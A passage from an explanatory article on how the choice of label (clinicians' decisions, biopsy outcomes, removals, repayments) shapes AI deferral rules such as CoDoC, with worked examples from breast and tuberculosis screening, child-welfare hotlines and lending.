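Let z be the AI's score and θ the threshold at which the AI recalls a woman. Let d be the clinicians' decision (1 for recall) and y the label (1 for cancer). Write f(z, d | y) for the share of women with label y who have score z and receive decision d. The advantage of deferring at a score below the threshold, where the AI would clear everyone, is then

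$$A(z)=\lambda f(z,1\mid 1)-(1-\lambda)f(z,1\mid 0)$$

The first term is the cancers that clinicians would catch and the second is the healthy women they would recall. At or above the threshold, the AI would recall everyone, so the clinicians can only change the result by clearing somebody:

$$A(z)=(1-\lambda)f(z,0\mid 0)-\lambda f(z,0\mid 1)$$

CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is positive. Suppose 2% of healthy women and 5% of women with cancer have scores just above the threshold, and clinicians would clear 90% of these healthy women and 40% of the women with cancer. Deferring spares 1.8% of all healthy women a recall but misses 2% of all cancers. With λ at 0.5 the advantage is −0.001, so the AI's decision stands. With λ at 0.4 it is 0.0028, so CoDoC defers these cases to the clinicians.

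The rule is hard to fit because cancers are rare. The UK data for fitting it covered 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, so a narrow band of scores may contain two or three. One reader's mistake could then change the sign of the advantage. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smooth the four distributions by replacing each case with a small bump and adding the bumps together. They use another 48,586 cases to choose how much to smooth. An earlier method, threshold search, picks the cut-offs that work best on the raw data. CoDoC and threshold search gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a US dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

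### Results on the UK test set

The test set covers 25,856 women screened between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. That window includes the next three-yearly screen and allows for late appointments. In the table below, the percentages come from the preprint and the counts are calculated from them. "Healthy" means no cancer was found within the window.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
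|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 260 | 1,830 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 280 | 990 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 269 | 1,550 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 301 | 2,090 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 267 | 890 |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% | 294 | 1,250 |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | 283 | 790 |

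The counts are approximate. The sensitivities for the first reader and for CoDoC with the first reader do not correspond to whole numbers out of 414, but all of them fit 402, so that comparison probably leaves out a few women with incomplete records. The table implies 49 recalls per 1,000 women for double reading and 41 for the last row, close to the 48 and 41 that Dvijotham and colleagues report separately.

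*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that the deferral rule produced 25% fewer false positives than standard practice without missing any true positives, and cut the number of cases clinicians read by two-thirds. The workload figure matches the preprint, in which readings per woman fall from 2.1 to 0.7. But false recalls in the preprint fall from 990 to 790, a cut of about 20%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, so the 25% may come from a different setting of the rule. Even a 20% cut would be a large gain alongside the reduced workload.

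Dvijotham and colleagues say that CoDoC with a single reader is more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's time. But according to the table, it finds about 13 fewer cancers than double reading and recalls about 100 fewer healthy women, an exchange that a screening programme might well not accept. Under their statistical test, a sensitivity up to five points lower still counts as "non-inferior", which is equivalent to missing about 21 more of the 414 cancers.

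Other results suggest that the rule had learned something about which scans the AI reads better and which the human reader does. For women over 70, the AI's specificity was much worse than the reader's, and CoDoC deferred their scans more often, although it was never given anyone's age. It also improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose decisions were not used in training. At a US screening centre new to the AI, CoDoC raised sensitivity from the reader's 50.0% to 56.9%, or specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%.

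All of this work is retrospective. The team replayed old decisions by readers who did not know that a machine would later pass them only the difficult cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as purely theoretical and not conducted in real clinical settings.

### If double reading supplied the label

Many hospitals have the readers' final decisions on file but no 39-month follow-up. Someone building a deferral rule there might use the final decision, an adjudicated label, as y. The counts below compare that decision with the 39-month outcome.

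| | Double reading recalls | Double reading clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 39 months | 280 | 134 | 414 |
| No cancer within 39 months | 990 | 24,450 | 25,440 |
| Total | 1,270 | 24,580 | about 25,850 |

With the swapped label, the 134 women in the top middle cell, almost a third of all those with cancer, count as healthy. The 990 women recalled unnecessarily count as diseased and make up 78% of everyone with a positive label. The proportion of missed cancers is similar outside these two screening centres. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% for the German programme, which also uses double reading.

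When the label is double reading's own decision, double reading has a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. The AI's accuracy against this label depends on how many of its recalls match the readers', which the preprint does not report. The totals limit it to between 89% and 98%, so it must be less accurate than double reading. Measured against the outcome, double reading is right for 95.6% of women and the AI for 93.4%.

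Each version of CoDoC's advantage function subtracts a penalty for one kind of clinician mistake, which is recalling healthy women in the first version and missing cancers in the second. If the label y is the clinicians' own decision, neither mistake is possible, so both penalties are zero at every score and the advantage is never negative, whatever λ the builder chooses. Unless the rule also penalizes clinician reading, it will then defer every case, except perhaps at scores where the AI and the clinicians always agree.

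The programme would do about 36,000 more readings, recall about 200 more healthy women and find slightly fewer cancers than it would with the outcome-trained version set for specificity. This system would still score 100% against the same labels.

Penalizing each human reading would produce some automation but would not solve the problem. The rule would leave the AI the scans on which it nearly always agrees with the readers, mostly those with very low scores, and this would save time fairly safely. But it would still send the readers the kinds of scans that the AI flags as suspicious and they usually clear, and they would clear them even when the AI was right.

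Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested a later version of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women from five UK screening services. Within 39 months, 2,001 cancers were found: 876 at the original screen, 336 between screens (interval cancers) and 789 at the next screen. The AI flagged about a quarter of the cancers in each of the last two groups, roughly 282 in total. If the labels had recorded only cancers found at the original screen, all of these flags would have counted as false alarms.

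The choice of label also reverses a ranking in this study. Against the 39-month outcome, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader and less than 50% for the final decision. Kelly and colleagues also report sensitivity for screen-detected cancers alone, to allow comparison with studies that ignore other cancers. On that measure, the same AI outputs have a sensitivity of 91.3%, below the final decision's 100%, which is guaranteed because a cancer only counts as screen-detected if the programme recalled the woman.

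Using the first reader as the human would not avoid the problem, because the first reader's opinion helps form the final decision. In the CoDoC test set, the AI found about nine more cancers than the first reader and recalled about 280 fewer healthy women. But the first reader could easily score higher than the AI if both were scored against the final decision.

### What the follow-up window counts

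Biopsy results are much better evidence than another reader's opinion, but a cancer found within 39 months may not have been visible on the original scan, because some tumours grow after the appointment. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even knowing what to look for, they saw nothing in 82 of them (68.9%). The other 37 had signs that the original readers had potentially missed.

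For a deferral rule this is less damaging than it sounds. A tumour that nobody could have seen counts against the AI and the readers equally, so it mostly cancels out when the rule compares them. If 69% of the 134 cancers missed by double reading were invisible to everyone, leaving them out would raise double reading's sensitivity from 67.6% to about 87% and the AI's from 64.9% to about 84%. Double reading would still be slightly ahead. (The Swiss figure is for interval cancers only, and the proportion may differ for those found at the next screen.)

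The errors cancel less completely if some of the AI's flags count as correct by luck. A label for the whole case only records that the woman developed cancer, so a flag counts as correct even if the AI marked the wrong spot. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI flagged a woman who later had an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases but the precise lesion in only 58.1%. Some of the remaining flags may reflect a general sign of risk, and others may be coincidence. Either way, a radiologist who followed up the marked spot might have found nothing and sent the woman home.

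There is also a bias in the other direction, because the readers decide who has a biopsy. When they recall a woman with a small, slow-growing tumour, the biopsy confirms it and their recall counts as correct. When only the AI flags such a tumour, nobody investigates, and if it isn't found within 39 months, the AI's flag counts as a false positive. The next screen may find these tumours, so a window that includes it reduces the bias considerably, but cannot remove it, because readers also decide whom to recall at that screen.

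Shorter windows bring the outcome label closer to the readers' judgment. CoDoC's second US dataset, from NYU Langone Health, counts a cancer only if a biopsy found it within 120 days. Of the 14,148 examinations in the training and test sets, only 368 led to a biopsy, and 61 of those biopsies found a malignant lesion. If the reader missed a woman's cancer, she would have had to return with symptoms within four months for it to be counted.

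Readers in that dataset have a sensitivity of 96.7%, against 62.7% for the UK's first readers. American radiologists may be better or may recall more women, but the window probably accounts for much of the difference. There seem to have been about 30 cancers in the test half, so the readers would have missed one. CoDoC could not improve on that and gained only in specificity, from 84.5% to 90.9%. The specificity result is more trustworthy, because healthy women whom the readers recalled unnecessarily still count as healthy. But a rule trained on this label learns little more about missed cancers than it would from the readers' own decisions.

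Published studies vary widely in how long they follow women after screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, includes six studies that report error rates. Two counted only screen-detected cancers, one followed the women for 12 months, and three followed them for 24 months.

The choice can determine whether a model appears to improve. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system that rates mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the proportion was almost unchanged, at 45.0% and 44.5%. A hospital that tracked only screen-detected cancers would see a clear improvement and would not learn that the update hadn't helped with the cancers that readers miss.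 Part of this may be because some tumours had not yet formed at the time of screening, so no update could have found them.

Longer follow-up takes time, and it can also leave outcomes missing. Kelly and colleagues found that local records of interval cancers were incomplete, so they added known cases until each service's data matched its reported rate. They also left out or replaced most women who had no later screen, because they could not confirm that these women were healthy. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who find it hard to attend screening.

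### Tuberculosis: the same test for everyone

Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC on tuberculosis, for which the outcome is easier to obtain. Between 2014 and 2016, three screening centres in Dhaka gave each visitor a chest X-ray and Xpert, a test for tuberculosis DNA in sputum. Xpert takes hours, whereas follow-up in breast screening takes years. All 23,954 people in the analysis had the test whatever their X-ray looked like, so a case the radiologist missed was as likely to be recorded as one the radiologist caught. Xpert also measures the disease on the day of the visit, so later infections cannot affect the label.

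Xpert can miss infections that a full sputum culture would find, a limitation Dvijotham and colleagues list. But its misses depend on what is in the sputum and have no obvious connection with how a radiologist reads an X-ray, so they should behave much like independent errors, which shrink a measured gap without reversing it.

The team compared five commercial AI systems with radiologists, who had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. For three of the systems, CoDoC improved specificity over the AI alone by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 points without a significant loss of sensitivity, and it needed a radiologist for about one case in three or four. For the two strongest systems, it could not reliably improve on the AI alone.

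To find out whether the problem lay in the method or the data, Dvijotham and colleagues trained the rule directly on the test set and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even with these advantages, it could hardly improve on the two strongest systems, so no rule based only on their scores would have helped much. The practical advice for a clinic with one of these two systems would be to let the AI decide alone. If the labels had come from the radiologists' readings, CoDoC would have recommended deferring to the radiologists with all five AI systems.

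### Studies in working programmes

Retrospective data cannot show what would have happened if someone had acted on the AI's flags. To find out, a programme has to use the AI during live screening. Two large studies have done this, but the AI did not decide cases alone in either, so they test a division of labour between AI and readers rather than a strict deferral rule.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI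 sent most scans to one radiologist and those with the highest scores to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this cut the reading workload by 44%.

The two studies' endpoints depend on the readers to different degrees. MASAI's detection rates come from a meta-analysis, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and its other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

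| Endpoint | With AI | Without AI | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: recalls per 1,000 women | 37.4 | 38.3 | The readers' decision |
| PRAIM: cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 | The readers' decision, then a biopsy |
| MASAI: cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | The readers' decision, then a biopsy |
| MASAI: interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | A diagnosis after a clear screen |
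| MASAI: sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Detected and interval cancers together |

Recall rates are not outcomes. Detection rates are partly outcomes, because a biopsy confirms each cancer, but they exclude cancers that everyone missed. The interval cancer rate is the only one in the table that directly measures how often the screening programme missed a cancer.

PRAIM does not have this figure yet. It followed each woman for at least 200 days, long enough to complete the paperwork on a cancer found at screening, but data on interval cancers are expected only after two to three years. Those data will be especially useful for the safety net, where radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The 1,156 alerts they rejected are the most important for training a deferral rule, because the AI and the radiologist disagreed and the radiologist's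 decision stood. Until the follow-up is complete, nobody knows how many of these women had cancer.

The same gap affects PRAIM's estimate of what full automation would do. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among 154,891 such scans. But the calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found, and many of those radiologists could see the "normal" tag. In the comparison group, where radiologists could not see the tag, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans tagged as normal, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, so this is at most weak evidence that the tag made radiologists less watchful.

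PRAIM's comparison also needed heavy statistical correction. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for scans the software had already tagged as normal. Before correction, the AI group had a higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. MASAI's random assignment avoids this problem, so its results are stronger evidence.

In MASAI, 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with 93 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's target of showing that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it does not establish that AI support lowers the rate. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer large or invasive interval cancers in the AI group, but present these comparisons as descriptive.

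The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The detection rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screen would probably have found many of the other extra cancers, and finding them earlier is the point of screening, but some may never have caused illness. The same concern applies to PRAIM, where 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive. A biopsy also confirms tumours that would never have caused illness, so even an outcome label counts them as successes for whoever recalled the woman.

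While a programme waits for such results, it may have to rely on agreement. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently on 9,266 women at two London services, with a threshold based on older scans. After two weeks it was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Outcomes were not yet available, so the team adjusted the threshold to bring the AI within two percentage points of the first reader's recall rate. The AI reached that target at one service, but at the other it still flagged 10% of women, compared with the first reader's 4.7%. Newer mammography machines had probably caused much of the excess, so the correction was sensible. But a recall rate only measures how many women the AI flags, and a stricter threshold also removes some flags that a later diagnosis would have confirmed.

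## Child-welfare screening: when the recorded outcome is the narrower label

In breast screening, the outcome was a better label than the readers' decisions because it included cancers they had missed. But a recorded outcome can leave out things that experts are right to consider, as happens at child-protection hotlines.

When someone reports that a child may be abused or neglected, a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate. A model can help by estimating risk from administrative records, but its builder has to choose an outcome for it to predict. Later removal from home is a convenient choice because the agency already records it. But call workers also look for children who need help and can safely stay with their parents. Suppose an investigator finds a home without heating, the agency arranges a repair, and the child stays. The investigation was worthwhile, but if removal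 is the outcome, the worker's decision to investigate counts as a false alarm.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, call this a construct gap, a gap between what matters for the decision and what the recorded label captures. They propose to narrow it by learning from call workers' past decisions in cases where the workers tend to agree.

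### How a recorded outcome can miss the target

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) distinguish the target that decision-makers have in mind from the proxy that a dataset records. For example, a hospital that wants to know who needs care may only have records of what each patient's care cost, and an employer interested in job performance may only have supervisors' reviews. Guerdan and colleagues call systematic differences between target and proxy "target variable bias" and identify five sources of it, drawing also on a wider literature about labels in decision support. The table lists several of the problems they discuss, with invented examples from a hotline.

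| Problem | What goes wrong | Hotline example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The label is an imperfect sign of the target | A neglected child stays at home, so the label is "no removal" |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | An investigation brings help that prevents a removal |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after some decisions | Nobody visits the family, so nobody finds grounds for removal |
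| Unobservables | The human knows things that the model's data lack | The caller describes an injury that no database contains |
| Omitted payoffs | Decision-makers care about more than the predicted risk | The worker weighs the distress that an investigation causes |

Guerdan and colleagues also find that tasks in which the decision affects the outcome are open to more kinds of bias than tasks in which it does not. In child-welfare screening, one of their examples, a call worker's decision can change what happens to the family. By contrast, a radiologist's decision can determine whether anyone finds a tumour, but not whether the tumour exists.

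Using removal as the outcome label can make the worker look worse or better than they are. If an investigation leads to help and the child stays at home, the worker's good decision to investigate counts as a mistake. But an investigation also makes removal more likely, because the agency would rarely be able to remove a child without one. A worker who wrongly dismisses a report may therefore be scored as right. Removal records alone don't show which effect is larger.

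This framework covers deferral. Guerdan and colleagues argue that many common assumptions about proxy labels are unlikely to hold in practice. They also reviewed experiments on how people make decisions with AI and found that only a small fraction examined anything related to target variable bias.

### Estimating agreement from single decisions

Call workers' decisions can contain information that removal records lack. A worker has heard the caller and can apply the agency's wider aims instead of predicting one event. Workers also make a decision on every report, whether or not an investigation follows. But individual workers make mistakes and have their own habits, and copying every past decision would copy those too.

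Agreement between workers would help separate a shared judgement from one person's habit. When several radiologists read each X-ray, a developer can count how often they agree. At a hotline, usually only one worker assesses each report, so De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate agreement indirectly, using influence functions.

An influence function approximates how a trained model's prediction would change if one training record had slightly more weight. Suppose a model predicts the probability f(x) that a worker would investigate report x. The influence of record i on that prediction is

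$$I_i(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ<sub>i</sub> is its loss on record i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. With this formula, the builder doesn't have to retrain the model once for every record. Summing the influences of all records from one worker shows how much the prediction depends on that worker.

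A simple example shows why this is useful. Suppose five workers each handled 20 near-identical reports and together investigated 95 of the 100. A model that predicts only the overall share assigns each report 0.95. Each record's influence is its decision (1 for "investigate", 0 for "dismiss") minus 0.95, so an investigation contributes +0.05 and a dismissal −0.95.

If each worker investigated 19 of the 20 reports, each worker's total influence is 19 × 0.05 − 0.95 = 0, and giving any worker more weight would not change the prediction. But if four workers investigated all 20 and the fifth investigated only 15, the first four each have a total of +1 and the fifth has −4. The prediction is 0.95 in both cases, but the workers all investigate at the same rate only in the first.

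In real data, no two reports are identical, and a prediction also depends on records of similar cases. The influence function accounts for this through the model, but similar reports must still reach different workers. If one worker handled every report from a particular school, we could not tell from the records whether colleagues would have made the same decisions.

### Combining the two labels

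The next step, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call label amalgamation, builds a new training label from the worker's decision d and the recorded outcome y:

$$\tilde y=\begin{cases}d & \text{where workers are estimated to be consistent}\\ y & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

Suppose workers almost always investigate reports of a toddler left alone overnight, although the agency later removes only 15% of these children. A model trained on removals predicts a 15% risk of removal for such reports. If it is trained on the amalgamated label, it predicts that they nearly always call for an investigation. If workers are split on vague reports of shouting next door, each decision depends heavily on which worker took the call, so the model is trained on removals for those reports.

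*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* tests its approach in simulations of a clinical setting and on real child-welfare data. Models trained on the combined label predicted better than models trained on outcomes alone or on expert decisions alone. In the hotline data, the combined approach improved recall for high-risk cases whose risk the experts had considered but a deployed model's labels had not fully captured.

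The two parts of the evaluation support different claims. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true target and can check whether a model has come closer to it. Real hotline data show that the problem also occurs in practice, but they don't include the full target. A gain on cases that experts considered risky is good evidence that the model has learned the experts' criteria, but weaker evidence that those criteria are right.

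### A test that applies to both labels

Even an accurately recorded outcome can be a worse proxy for the target in some groups than in others. Mhasawade and colleagues offer causal criteria for detecting this, and the test depends on whether the proxy causes the target or the reverse.

If the target causes the proxy, the proxy is unbiased when it does not depend on group membership among cases with the same target value. For removal to be an unbiased proxy for danger, two children in equal danger must be equally likely to be removed, whatever their families' income or race. Removal is therefore a biased proxy if the agency removes poor children more readily than other children in equal danger.

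If the proxy causes the target, the test is instead whether the target is equally common in every group among cases with the same proxy value. Suppose a builder uses a parent's untreated addiction as a proxy for later harm to the child. Among families with the same level of addiction, later harm should be equally common in every group. But it would be less common in a group with more relatives nearby who could look after the child.

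Mhasawade and colleagues applied these ideas to synthetic health-insurance data covering 48,784 patient-years, built to match data from an earlier study of racial bias in a care programme. They treated medical spending as a biased proxy for health and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. Black patients in the United States tend to have less access to care, so they can be sicker than other patients with the same medical spending.

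A model that predicted spending without using race gave some Black and White patients the same risk score, although the Black patients had more chronic conditions and lower spending. Adding race made spending about equal between Black and White patients at the score where patients could be considered for the programme, so the model became fairer as judged by spending, the recorded outcome. But it also widened the gap in chronic conditions, so Black patients had to be even sicker relative to White patients to get the same score.

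Spending is an outcome label, but making the model fit it better in each group made the model reflect patients' needs less accurately. So a builder cannot assume that a label is safe just because it records an event.

Experts' decisions are also a biased proxy if call workers investigate one group more readily than another when the children are in equal danger. Comparing the decisions with removals may not reveal this, because both come from the same agency and can share a bias. Mhasawade and colleagues simulated a case with two biased proxies, one a cause of the target and the other an effect of it. Models trained on either proxy were miscalibrated between groups when tested against the true target.

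Their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy to identify a biased one, and they leave open how to proceed without one. Even an unbiased proxy can hide a problem if it is too noisy. In another of their simulations, two unbiased proxies both revealed a model's fault, but the fault looked smaller with the noisier proxy.

### When experts agree and are wrong

One objection to learning from agreement is that call workers can agree for bad reasons, such as a shared prejudice about a neighbourhood. Shared error then looks the same as shared knowledge, as it did with the clinic's panel. Influence functions do not solve this because they measure only how similar the workers' decisions are.

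De-Arteaga and colleagues describe expert decisions as a rich but imperfect source of information, and they defend learning from them because the alternative is imperfect too. A builder who refuses to learn from call workers must still choose a label, which in practice means using removal from the home and accepting whatever it leaves out. The researchers therefore present their method as an option for managers and designers who want to learn from experts where those experts are consistent. The experts' role is limited, because the label still comes from the outcome wherever they disagree.

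This is a good argument against treating the recorded outcome as the truth, but it doesn't establish which label is better for a particular kind of report, and the available records may not either. Suppose workers investigate every report of a certain kind, and the agency later removes 20% of the children from their homes. Even if all of those children needed the investigation, we wouldn't know how many of the others needed it too.

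| Share who needed an investigation | Workers' decisions match the need | Removal matches the need |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 90% |

In the first row, removal is the wrong label for the 50% of children who needed an investigation but stayed at home. In the second row, removal is wrong for only 10% of children, but the workers investigate 70% of the families needlessly. The archive looks the same in both rows, with complete agreement among workers and a removal rate of 20%. The workers' decisions are the better label when more than 60% of the children needed an investigation.

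That threshold assumes that a missed child and a needless investigation are equally bad. If missing a child is four times as bad, the workers' decisions become the better label once 36% of the children needed an investigation. An agency that worries mainly about missed children therefore has more reason to train on cautious workers' decisions, although this subjects more families to needless investigations.

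Agreement among workers is better evidence of knowledge when they reached their decisions separately. If the agency's rules require an investigation for every report about a baby, complete agreement on those reports reflects the rule and is little evidence of what workers would have decided on their own. The rule may be a good one, but additional decisions that follow it add no information.

The date of the records matters for the same reason. Guerdan and colleagues point out that before an agency introduces a model, decisions come from human judgement alone, but afterwards they may incorporate the model's predictions. Suppose workers see a risk score and nearly always investigate when it is high. Their decisions would look very consistent under an influence function, and label amalgamation would then train the next model partly on the previous model's predictions. A builder can avoid this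 by using decisions that workers made before the score was introduced or without seeing it.

Agreement is also more convincing when there is a known reason why the outcome misses what the experts see. In the example of the unheated home, the help that followed the investigation explains why there was no removal. Without such an explanation for a kind of report, the builder has little reason to trust the workers' decisions over the outcome. Someone could check a sample, for instance by asking outside reviewers to read the investigators' findings. Their verdicts would still be agreement labels, but they would draw on information from the home visit that the call worker did not have.

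### What a narrow outcome does to deferral

A narrow outcome label should also distort the division of cases between model and human. This is an inference from the work above, since De-Arteaga and colleagues use expert consistency to improve a model's predictions and not to decide who handles which report. (Mhasawade and colleagues describe the method as deferring to historical expert decisions, but this happens when the builder makes the training labels.)

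Suppose 300 of 1,000 similar reports concern children who need an investigation. The agency later removes 80 of these children from their homes, and no others. A call worker investigates 240 of the 300, including 72 of the 80, and also investigates 70 families needlessly. A model trained on removals flags 100 reports, which concern 65 of the 80 removed children, 15 of the other 220 who need an investigation, and 20 who do not.

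| | Reports flagged | Accuracy against the wider need | Accuracy against removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call worker | 310 | 87.0% | 75.4% |
| Model trained on removals | 100 | 76.0% | 95.0% |

The worker is 11 points more accurate than the model on what the agency cares about, but almost 20 points less accurate against the recorded outcome. A deferral rule trained on removals would therefore leave the whole group to the model, which would miss 220 of the 300 children, compared with 60 for the worker.

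In 168 of the 246 decisions scored as the worker's mistakes under the removal label, the worker investigated a child who needed it but stayed at home. The model scores well on the same label because it has been trained to screen out nearly all of these children. Its errors match cases that the removal outcome leaves out, much as the model trained on panel labels outscored the specialist by repeating the panel's omissions.

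Giving more weight to missed removals, as CoDoC's λ does for missed cancers, would not help much. The worker misses 8 removals and the model misses 15, but the worker has 238 apparent false alarms to the model's 35. The builder would have to treat a missed removal as more than 29 times as bad as a false alarm before the rule deferred to the worker. The weight applies only to the 80 children whose removal is on record, so the worker would still get no credit for helping the other 220.

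The worker's influence on the outcome offsets some of this. The agency may remove some children only because the worker ordered an investigation. It may also never discover the danger to children whose reports the worker dismissed. If it never removed the eight children whom the worker missed, the worker's measured errors would fall from 246 to 238. The model would still have at most 58 errors, so the rule would make the same choice.

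A human decision that disagrees with a narrow outcome can still be a mistake. The example assumes that the 168 extra investigations served the agency's purpose. If the worker ordered them because the callers disliked their neighbours, the removal label would correctly mark them as mistakes. A human can also predict the narrow outcome better than the model, especially when the phone call contains information that the model lacks, and the rule would then defer to the human anyway.

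Label amalgamation could give the model wider criteria, but the builder should not also use the amalgamated label to score the workers. Where workers are consistent, that label is their own decision, so the rule would defer all those reports to them, as it would with double reading's decisions in the breast-screening example.

One solution is to have a second worker independently assess a sample of reports and use that decision as the reference label for the first worker's. Suppose each worker would independently choose to investigate 95% of a certain kind of report, and nothing on file predicts the exceptions. Two workers would then agree on 90.5% of these reports, while a model that always recommends an investigation would match the second worker on 95%, so the deferral rule would leave these reports to the model. This saves workers' time and keeps their wider criteria if their consistency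 reflects knowledge. But if it reflects a shared prejudice, the model will apply that prejudice to every such family, without the occasional exceptions workers would make.

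## Lending and fraud: outcomes that arrive late and only for some cases

Repayment is a better measure of what a lender cares about than removal from home is of what a child-protection agency cares about. A lender's problems with outcome labels are more practical, since the labels take a long time to arrive and never arrive for applicants the lender refused.

### How long a loan takes to produce a label

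Under the Basel framework, the international rules for bank capital, banks estimate the chance that a borrower will default within one year. They generally treat a borrower as in default once a material payment is more than 90 days late. If the first payment is due after a month, a borrower cannot default by this measure until the loan's fifth month, and the lender must wait the full year to confirm that no default occurred.

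A lender that trains a deferral rule on one year's loans, and waits a year for each outcome, uses records that are one to two years old. Conditions can change much faster than that, especially in fraud. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) uses eight months of account-opening applications from a large European bank. Its authors expected the data to drift even in that time as fraudsters learned to fool the bank's model. A rule trained on year-old cases might learn who is better at spotting tricks that fraudsters have since dropped.

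In commercial lending, even a long wait may not produce a usable label. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) notes that defaults on commercial loans are extremely rare and that banks typically renegotiate these loans one by one. Its model is instead trained to reproduce loan officers' decisions, which makes the officer's decision an agreement label. The paper also notes that a bank may have goals other than minimising defaults.

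### Three labels for one application

A consumer lender can use labels that arrive sooner than defaults. A second underwriter can assess an application the same day, and early missed payments show up within months. An invented example shows how much the choice of label can matter. A lender receives 1,000 applications from people with irregular incomes. It records which applicants an underwriter and a model would each refuse, then grants every loan as an experiment so that every application has an outcome.

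| Misses an early payment | Defaults | Borrowers | Underwriter would refuse | Model would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 650 | 40 | 15 |
| Yes | No | 150 | 80 | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | 150 | 115 | 120 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 260 | 190 |

A second underwriter, who learned the job in the same office, agrees with the first on 910 applications and with the model on 830. The three labels then give three different rankings.

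| Reference label | When it is known | Underwriter | Model | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second underwriter's decision | Same day | 91% | 83% | Underwriter |
| Early missed payment | A few months | 83% | 83% | Either |
| Default | A year or more | 82% | 88% | Model |

The borrowers in the second row account for most of the change. These 150 people are short of cash at first but repay in the end. The underwriter would refuse 80 of them, and the model would refuse only 40. The second underwriter also tends to refuse such borrowers, so these refusals tend to be scored as correct under the agreement label. They are also scored as correct under the early-payment label, because these borrowers do miss a payment. Only under the default label are they scored as mistakes.

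*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern at a high-cost lender in the UK. Applicants reached loan examiners more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how profitable borderline applicants were. The examiners were biased against immigrants and older people when judged by long-run profit, but there was no evidence of bias on the short-run measure that the lender used to evaluate its examiners.

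Dobbie and colleagues attribute this to the examiners' incentives. Examiners evaluated on short-term results have a reason to refuse applicants who are short of cash, even those who would be profitable later. The researchers also found that a decision rule based on predicted long-run profit could raise profits and remove the bias. A deferral rule trained on the short-run measure would probably have left these applicants with the examiners.

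An early missed payment is a real event and often a good predictor of default. But a lender should check how the two are related in each group of borrowers before using early missed payments in place of defaults.

### Applicants the lender refused

In ordinary business, the lender would have followed the underwriter's decisions and made only 740 of the 1,000 loans. The underwriter approved all 740, so the underwriter's only visible mistakes are the 60 loans that defaulted. Suppose the model would have refused 20 of those 60, along with 25 loans that were repaid. It would then make 65 errors (40 missed defaults and 25 wrong refusals) to the underwriter's 60, and a rule trained on these loans would choose the underwriter.

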